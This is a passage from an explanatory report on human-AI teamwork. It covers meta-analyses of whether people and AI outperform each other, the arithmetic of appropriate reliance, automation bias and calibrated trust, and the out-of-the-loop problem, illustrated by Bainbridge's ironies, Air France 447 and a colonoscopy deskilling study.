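Most of these experiments used older AI that classified images or predicted outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. In the run of 26 October 2026, the agents drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

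The pattern was the same, with augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The drop in synergy from −0.23 isn't evidence that teams have got worse, because the two intervals overlap and removing the outlying experiments changes the new figure to −0.20. But a better AI raises the standard a team has to beat, so synergy won't necessarily become more common as models improve.

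Only 54 of the 451 experiments (12%) measured how the AI performed alone. The rest could find augmentation but couldn't show whether the team did worse than the AI would have alone. The 54 may also be unusual in other ways. Because peer review takes months, many of the experiments must have tested models older than those available in October 2026.

The method could have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked a further 30. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and two models can miss the same errors. Still, random mistakes are unlikely to have produced a result so close to that of a manual analysis of different studies.

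In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The new collection, from 2026, contains more evidence, and its experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and synergy than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, because such experiments may differ from the others in many ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of factors examined.

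Medical trials fit the general pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In a later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second. Neither of the last two trials showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone, but the trials may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

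### Fake reviews, birds and satellite pictures

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal in their 2024 results with two tasks from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

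Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, a co-author, gave the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It is plausible, but given the details of the experiment, these two tasks support it less strongly than they appear to in the table.

Cabrera and colleagues simulated an AI by showing online workers prepared answers with a fixed number of mistakes. Each person judged 30 items. The mock AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one difficult group, and one of the five in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, although the researchers told participants it was 90%. Each task had three versions, each done by about 25 people: one without AI, one with it, and one with AI plus warnings on the difficult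 items, such as a note that the model was only 20% accurate for that type.

The "together" figures appear to come from the version with warnings, because the published intervals for that version centre on gains of 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. Without the warnings, the AI did not significantly improve people's accuracy on either task. In the bird task, people read, for example, that the model confuses two classes 80% of the time. If the AI had picked one of two such woodpeckers, they had a strong hint to choose the other. Some of the 90% may therefore reflect information in the warnings rather than people's own skill at judging the AI.

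The third task in the experiment was classifying satellite pictures. People scored about 90% alone, far above the AI's 73%, so the reversal would predict a clear gain from teaming, but there was no significant gain. These people could already spot the AI's mistakes without help, and the AI could add little to their own judgments. Besides a strong human partner, a team needs a machine that is right in some of the cases the person gets wrong.

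Participants judging the fake reviews could have done better by reversing the AI's answer where it was usually wrong. A review is either real or fake, so if an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who knew nothing about reviews could have scored 26 out of 30 (19 + 3 + 4), or 87%, by accepting the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary items and reversing it on the 10 with warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings weren't actionable enough. Participants had the necessary information, but they would have had to work out for themselves that a very unreliable AI's answers are useful when reversed.

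### Why reliance decides the outcome

With only two possible answers, whenever a person and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. That makes it possible to work out when a team will succeed. Every case falls into one of four groups:

- both partners are right, in a share b of cases;
- only the AI is right, in a share dA;
- only the person (the human) is right, in a share dH;
- both are wrong, in the remainder.

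The AI alone scores b + dA and the person alone scores b + dH. Now let the person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, she keeps the shared answer. If only the AI is right, she follows it with probability rA. If only she is right, she keeps her own answer with probability rH. The team's accuracy is then:

b + rA·dA + rH·dH

The team beats the AI alone only if this is greater than b + dA, which simplifies to:

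rH·dH > (1 − rA)·dA

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI's mistake. The right side is the share in which she overrules the AI when it is right. The team does better than the AI alone only if the left side is larger.

Suppose b is 0.50, dA is 0.23 and dH is 0.05. These values reproduce the 73% and 55% from the fake reviews, but the split is assumed. Different people did the task with and without AI, so the experiment could not measure how often the same person and the AI were both right. The table shows 1,000 cases for a person with an rH of 0.8 and an rA of about 0.65, which produce the observed 69%.

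| Who is right | Cases | Person alone gets | AI alone gets | Team gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Only the AI | 230 | 0 | 230 | 150 |
| Only the person | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 220 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 730 | 690 |

This person judges fairly well, siding with the right partner in 190 of the 280 disagreements. But she rescues only 40 cases and spoils 80, because the AI is the only one who is right far more often than she is. With rH at 0.8, the team beats the AI only if she spoils fewer than 40 of the 230 cases that the AI alone gets right, so rA must exceed about 0.83. Even perfect judgement would bring the team only to 780, because both partners are wrong in the other 220 cases.

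Encouraging her to trust the AI more can't produce synergy by itself. If she follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, the team's score ranges from 55% if she never follows it to 73% if she always does. For the team to score above 73%, she needs some ability to tell in which disagreements the AI is right.

The same arithmetic explains why a stronger human partner helps. If dH is larger than dA, a person who mostly keeps her own answer already does well, and she needs to recognise only some of the AI's good suggestions for the team to do better than either would alone. The formula doesn't cover tasks with many possible answers, such as the bird task, where both partners can be wrong in different ways and a warning can point to a third answer.

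Accuracy can also be the wrong measure when a rare error does far more harm than an ordinary one. Vaccaro and colleagues mention radiology and bail decisions as examples. Suppose that a mistake on any of the 50 cases that only the person gets right does five times as much harm as any other mistake. By correcting 40 of them, she prevents as much harm as 200 ordinary mistakes would do, which outweighs the 80 mistakes she adds. A hospital would be right to keep her, even though the team's accuracy is four points below the AI's.

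### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated trust

A person with a high rA accepts good advice, and a person with a high rH resists bad advice. Someone with calibrated trust does both, because her reliance on the machine matches how reliable it is in the case at hand. Knowing its average accuracy isn't enough for this, since the accountant may know that her agent is right about 96% of invoices and still not know whether this invoice is among the other 4%.

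*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually measure both by having a person answer first, showing her the AI's advice and letting her answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this procedure to define two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often she switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, which corresponds to rA. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she keeps her own answer when only she was right, which corresponds to rH. Researchers can infer nothing about reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

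Leaving out cases of agreement avoids a confusion in earlier research. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed that teams often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people trusted it too little. But when researchers counted the mistakes, most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people trusted the AI too much.

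The 1,000 cases show how both can be true. The team made 310 mistakes. The person rejected correct advice in 80 of them and accepted wrong advice in the other 230, but she would have made the same mistake without the AI in 220 of those 230. An organisation that looked only at the 230 might tell her to be more sceptical, which would probably make the team worse.

Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often someone follows the AI when the two disagree. They split any shortfall into the part due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part due to following it in the wrong cases. In the example, the AI is right in 230 of 280 disagreements, so someone who could always tell who was right would follow it 82% of the time. The person follows it 160 times, or 57%. If she had followed it 160 times only when it was right, and kept her own answer in all 50 cases where she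 was right, the team would have scored 710. The team actually falls 90 cases short of a perfect 780, with 70 of those due to following the AI too seldom and 20 to following it in the wrong cases.

The two losses call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who underestimates the AI may only need to see how accurate it was on past cases. Someone who knows its accuracy but still relies on it in the wrong cases may need better information about each case, a stronger incentive to think, or a procedure that makes her form her own view first.

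People are also prone to automation bias, a form of over-reliance on machines. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, describes it as favouring a machine's suggestions even over correct information that contradicts them. This leads to errors of commission, such as a nurse giving the dose on the robot's label even though the current prescription specifies a different one. It also leads to errors of omission, such as failing to notice a missed dose because the system raised no alarm. People who stop checking a machine may also lose track of the work.

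In the bird experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people without AI could tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse, because they accepted wrong labels for birds they could probably have identified themselves. Experts can be at risk too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested a medical agent called PULSE with physicians ranging from trainees to senior specialists. PULSE helped them correct their first diagnoses and consider more possibilities, but it also introduced a risk of automation bias.

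People may under-rely on an AI because they are confident in their own ability, or because they think less of advice that comes from a machine, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. In a two-answer task with a strong AI, under-reliance can hurt the team's performance more than automation bias does, as in the example.

People's own reports are a poor measure of how much they rely on a machine. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reliance people reported correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who looked at the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report more.

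### Explanations and feedback

Designers have most often tried to improve people's reliance on AI by having it explain its answers. They expect that a person who can see the reasoning will notice when it is bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations rarely led to teams that outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, and sometimes made reliance worse.

Explanations can persuade people to follow an AI without making them better at judging its advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice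 from bad. People followed the AI somewhat more, which helps as long as the AI is usually right.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI explanations, but in 2026 they found more augmentation where the AI gave them. These findings may be compatible if explanations mainly make people follow a strong AI more often. People would then do better than they would alone, but they still wouldn't beat the AI, because that requires catching its mistakes.

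In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues attribute much of the pessimism about human–AI teams to the design of the experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never revealed the right answers, so participants could not learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions in which people learned the outcome after each case.

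| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

With feedback, a person can learn that fluent explanations often accompany wrong answers, or that a certain kind of reason is usually sound. Without it, she can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing. The loss without feedback is fairly well established, but the interval for the gain with feedback includes zero, so there may be no gain. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

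Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate, and in some work it isn't. The accountant learns within days if a supplier disputes a payment. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who moved away, and an officer who rejects a battle plan won't find out whether it would have worked. The nearest substitute in such work would be practice on past cases with known outcomes.

### Confidence scores

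An AI can also show how confident it is in each answer, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, this had no significant effect on synergy. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), Li and Steyvers help explain how this could happen by distinguishing two qualities that a confidence score can have.

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. They discriminate if correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in everything is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding when to overrule it. Li and Steyvers call the ability to discriminate "metacognitive sensitivity". They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong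 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In their mathematical model, a less accurate AI can be the better partner. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and can choose between two AI systems. The first is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence. She does best by always following it, which makes her right 80% of the time too.

The second system is right only 75% of the time. In 600 of 1,000 cases it reports 95% confidence and is right in 570. In the other 400 it reports 45% confidence and is right in 180. She should follow it in the first group and use her own judgement in the second, where she gets 280 right. Together they get 85% right. On Li and Steyvers's measure, counting ties as half, the first system scores 0.5 and the second about 0.82.

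Li and Steyvers also found such reversals in a set of noisy photographs that people and image classifiers had labelled separately. But their rule for combining the answers always chose the partner more likely to be right. Live teams have to apply that rule themselves, and a person who thinks she is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70% will overrule the AI too often. The result supports choosing an AI by more than its accuracy, but doesn't show that people will use the scores well.

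### Warnings, training and accountability

The warnings that Cabrera and colleagues gave participants are a simple form of training, because they teach people where the AI tends to fail. They worked as intended for the woodpeckers. In the other cases, their more consistent effect was to make people follow the AI more often on items without a warning. People seem to have felt safer accepting the AI's answers on those items once they knew where the mistakes were concentrated. Participants with warnings also improved during the review and bird tasks, while those with the AI alone showed no significant learning. A software update can make the warnings out of date, so they would have to change with the model.

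General knowledge of AI protects people less dependably. RAND describes a study of clinical decision-support software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the software too much, while novices and experts had better-calibrated trust. One possible reason is that a short course teaches people what a system can do before they have seen enough of its failures. RAND recommends that organisations teach staff about a system's limits and where it is likely to fail, and start them on less critical tasks.

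According to the same commentary, making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. The commentary gives no figures, so it supports trying accountability but doesn't show how much it helps. It also matters what people are held accountable for, because they respond to what they expect to be blamed for. If a hospital investigates a nurse only when she overrules the software and a patient suffers, she can protect herself by always accepting its advice, which would raise rA to 1 and reduce rH to zero. If she is accountable for the accuracy of the final decision, whether she or the software proposed it, she has a reason to check the software's advice.

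An organisation can also measure whether its own team works. In an MIT Sloan article, Michelle Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already use. The article recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where such a test is impractical, an organisation can estimate rA and rH by logging the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the outcome.

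The accountant's role sheet doesn't provide for this. She reads 60 of the agent's decisions each month, which gives an estimate of the agent's error rate, but nobody checks the decisions in which she overrules it. Her manager could ask her to record her own answer before she sees the agent's suggestion, then have a colleague review every disagreement without knowing who proposed which match. With only about a dozen doubtful invoices a month, he would need most of a year's records to tell whether she corrected more matches than she spoiled.

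## Why people lose track of the work and take over late

The accountant can correct her agent only if she still knows how to match an invoice and roughly what is in this month's accounts. After the agent has done most of the matching for a year, she may know less about both, and the invoices that reach her are the ones it couldn't settle. The same thing happens in cockpits and control rooms, where people have much less time. Because the machine does the routine work, people stop practicing it and turn their attention elsewhere. When the machine can't handle a case, they have to do the hardest part of the job with little recent knowledge of what has been happening.

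Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It comes partly from a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A control-room operator with good situation awareness sees the pressure in a tank rising, understands that a valve has stuck, and foresees that the tank will burst in two minutes. People can see every instrument and still not understand what the readings mean. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

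People also lose track of the work and take over late because their skills fade. This happens over months or years, whereas attention can lapse within minutes, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the problem, drawing mainly on industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

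People are poor at watching displays where very little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not do it effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987 because its flaps and slats were in the wrong position for take-off. The crew relied on a warning system that failed to alert them, and only one person aboard survived.

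Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also expected to supervise a computer that the company installed because it can weigh more factors than they can, and faster. They therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process is harder to recall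 when it is seldom used, and people don't gain it from classroom teaching alone.

Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for that preparation. Something is probably already wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual, but she is likely to have less.

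An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s whose autopilot used the rudder to counter a gradual engine failure. The pilot didn't know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the ocean. Because compensation can hide a fault, Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

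In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely require anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She argued from scattered studies and plant practice, so she didn't measure how large these effects are. The retrospective *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) treats her questions as still open.

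### What happened when experimenters made the automation fail

In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions in a specialised field. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The results also depended on how much control people had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Similarly, a passenger learns less about a route than the driver does, although both see the same road.

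Kaber and Endsley tested recovery more systematically. Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved toward the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for any that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they had to plan. The experiment used its own ten-level scale for dividing four functions between person and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

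The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed over full manual control for a minute at three random moments. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked them what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

In normal operation, students did best when the computer helped carry out their choices and left the planning to them. But if they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process, they recovered more slowly from a failure and then handled fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley suggest these students were concentrating on future tasks and so paid less attention to what was happening at the time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which apparently describes the same experiment, also reports that automating the execution of a task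 helped most while everything worked but hurt recovery after a failure.

More surprisingly, students' answers during the freezes showed that they understood the state of the task better when the computer selected the option or shared in selecting it, even under full automation. This was probably because they had more time to look at the screen. So automating more of a task doesn't always reduce a person's understanding of it, and a person who knows what is going on may still be slow to act.

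The trials were too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the slow recoveries must have had another cause, such as divided attention. Three failures in ten minutes is also far more than normally occur in a real control room. After one failure, students had good reason to expect another, so an operator who has seen none for two years might do considerably worse.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation. The degree rises as a machine does more at each stage of a task or takes on later stages, such as deciding and acting. More automation improved routine performance but led to worse performance when the automation failed, and a loss of situation awareness helped to explain the decline. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that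 taller trees fall harder.

Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much worse people then do at taking over. Suppose the added automation saves a plant $10 in every hour without a failure but adds $100,000 to the damage in an hour with one. It saves money overall only if fewer than about one hour in 10,000 includes a failure.

More reliable automation fails less often, but each failure may be more expensive. The National Academies quote what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and to take over when they need to. If the extra damage from a failed takeover doubled to $200,000, the plant would have to halve its failure rate to break even.

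Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They have argued elsewhere that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not apply to them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulator study was not a proper test.

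One study that finds no effect can't rule it out, especially when specialists dispute the test. But expert crews in a realistic control room are more like the people designers care about than students eliminating boxes are. The effect is fairly well supported for simplified tasks but still uncertain for trained teams at work.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier driving studies also disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' mental workload and whether it makes them look away from the road more. Some of the disagreement may come from what drivers do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorated when they took up other tasks. A highly automated car lets them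 do that, whereas a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road. The National Academies point out that automation is often meant to let people do something else, so it is unrealistic to expect them to keep watching.

### The time budget for a takeover

A takeover succeeds only if the person finishes it before harm occurs. Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting all use up the available time:

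n + u + d + a < T

Here n, u, d and a are the times for the four steps, and T is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm.

Suppose a valve sticks and a tank will burst 120 seconds after the pressure starts to rise. The figures below are illustrative, in seconds.

| Step | Operator running the plant by hand | Operator supervising | Operator supervising, with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
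| Notice the rise | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Understand the cause | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Decide what to do | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Act | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 110 |

The operator who runs the plant by hand has more than a minute to spare. The supervisor without an alarm is half a minute late. An alarm brings her total time below the limit, but it only helps her notice the problem sooner. She still has to work out what has happened.

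Ten seconds is also a poor margin because takeover times vary. If they are normally distributed with an average of 110 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 31% of takeovers will take longer than 120 seconds. If the control system could detect the valve starting to stick and raise the alarm 40 seconds before the pressure began to rise, the operator would have 160 seconds, and only about 0.6% of takeovers would be late. A designer who tests only whether the average operator can finish in time would miss this difference.

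Bainbridge used the same reasoning to set practical limits on manual control. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the process. For failures between these extremes, well-practised emergency actions can give operators more time.

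Office work usually allows more time to take over, but it can also take longer to understand. If the accountant's agent stops an hour before a payment run and she needs 90 minutes to work out what it has done, she will be late even if she notices the message immediately.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

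The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The wrong readings lasted about a minute at most. The engines and controls still worked, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed calls for holding a suitable pitch and thrust.

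The co-pilot at the controls took over within seconds but pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but he didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

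The crew noticed the disconnection at once and acted quickly, but the takeover went wrong because they didn't understand what had happened. The BEA concluded that they probably never realised they had simply lost their airspeed information. They had over four minutes before impact but less than one minute before the aircraft approached a stall, after which recovery became much harder.

The aircraft's behaviour made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the data to become valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm.

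Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators also applies. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude, where the thin air makes it handle differently, or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Skill decay is not quite the right description, because they had never been taught these skills. The autopilot normally did this part of the flying, which made the gap in training easy to overlook.

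Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so automation didn't make the accident inevitable. The BEA also described surprise, poor coordination between the pilots and a failure to apply the procedure. It recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

### Endoscopists without their AI

The accident can't show whether people lose a skill they already have. Researchers tried to measure this in a study of colonoscopy published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

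*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The doctors were experienced, and after the software was introduced they used it in some examinations but not in others. The main measure was the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one adenoma.

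| Examinations | Patients with an adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). A decline of that size matters because doctors can't remove adenomas they miss.

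The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. No group of doctors went without AI throughout, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over those months. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors might find fewer growths.

The last row of the table also suggests that skill loss may not explain the whole decline. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in fewer patients than doctors working without it had before. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, so patients or working conditions may have changed as well. Skill loss could still explain part of the decline.

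Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have become less watchful without losing their ability to recognise an adenoma. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious patch might search less actively when no box appears. A stronger study would assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. Repeating the test a few weeks later would help show whether the doctors had picked up a habit that soon fades or lost a skill they would have to relearn.

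### Keeping people able to take over

Designers can keep people active by leaving them part of the task. Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, had 12 professional pilots fly a simulation in which they tracked a course, monitored instruments and attacked targets. Only the targeting was automated. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it left some of these steps to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, even though they had more to do.

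The experiment supports keeping people busy with related work, but it included only 12 pilots. The National Academies judge that intermediate levels of automation improve situation awareness compared with full automation, though generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. Asking the person only to approve each step may help little, because people with automation bias tend to accept what the machine proposes.

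Periodic manual work helps operators keep their skills as well as stay attentive. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Operators at one plant seem to have wanted more manual control, because managers had to be present at night to keep them from switching the process to manual.

The National Academies cite experiments in which alternating between manual and automated control reduced workload, improved people's engagement and helped them retain skills. People can be caught unprepared if the machine decides when to switch, but if they have to decide themselves, they may be too busy to do it when they most need help. A fixed schedule avoids both problems, although it can't respond to a sudden rise in workload.

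When people practise a task by hand, they may do it worse than the machine would. The accountant can match the first 20 invoices each month herself, before her agent sees them, and spend perhaps an hour on it. But if a hospital switches off useful detection software so that a doctor can practise, the doctor may miss a patient's adenoma. Doctors could practise without that risk on recorded examinations with known results.

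Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching people general problem-solving strategies and exposing them to rare events that the trainer knows about but they don't. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 192 articles and found promise in cross-training and in methods that have people and AI learn together, but the studies differed too much for clear conclusions.

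Earlier alerts increase T, as in the tank example, and an alert that names the likely cause could shorten the time needed to understand the problem. But earlier signs are usually weaker, so the system will raise more false alarms, and Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse people. The National Academies note that displays explaining what the machine is doing help only once the person is looking at them, and people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and outside the centre of their vision.

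Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, two of the researchers behind coactive design, argue that people recover badly because designers haven't supported the joint parts of the work. They object to blaming automation itself and consider "out of the loop" too vague an explanation. If they're right, better support for observability, predictability and directability should reduce the problem without reducing the amount of automation.

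Their explanation fits several of the cases. The 747's autopilot hid how hard it was working, and on Air France 447 the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, an operator who could inspect and change the robot's scripts recovered from all eight script failures. But she was an expert, actively working in runs of at most 30 minutes, and she had reason to expect trouble. Her success doesn't show that a good display would hold someone's attention through months of uneventful monitoring, and a display can't replace practice a pilot has never had. A direct test would keep the degree of automation the same, improve only the support for joint work, and compare how well people recovered.

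When people can't take over in time, designers can let the machine handle the emergency. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that automatically takes control when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies report that the system has saved several lives but may make pilots more complacent. A pilot who relies on it has less reason to watch the aircraft's altitude and will be in greater danger if it fails.

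## Why a machine partner's behaviour is hard to predict

A pilot knows roughly what an automatic collision-avoidance system will do, because engineers built it to respond in one way to one kind of danger. More flexible machines are harder to predict, even when nothing is broken. They meet conditions unlike those they were trained on, fill gaps in their instructions in unexpected ways, and can give different results for the same request. Developers also replace them with new versions, which may behave differently. People change how they work when they work with a machine, so tests of the machine alone are a poor guide to how the two will behave together.

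### Unfamiliar conditions and gaps in instructions

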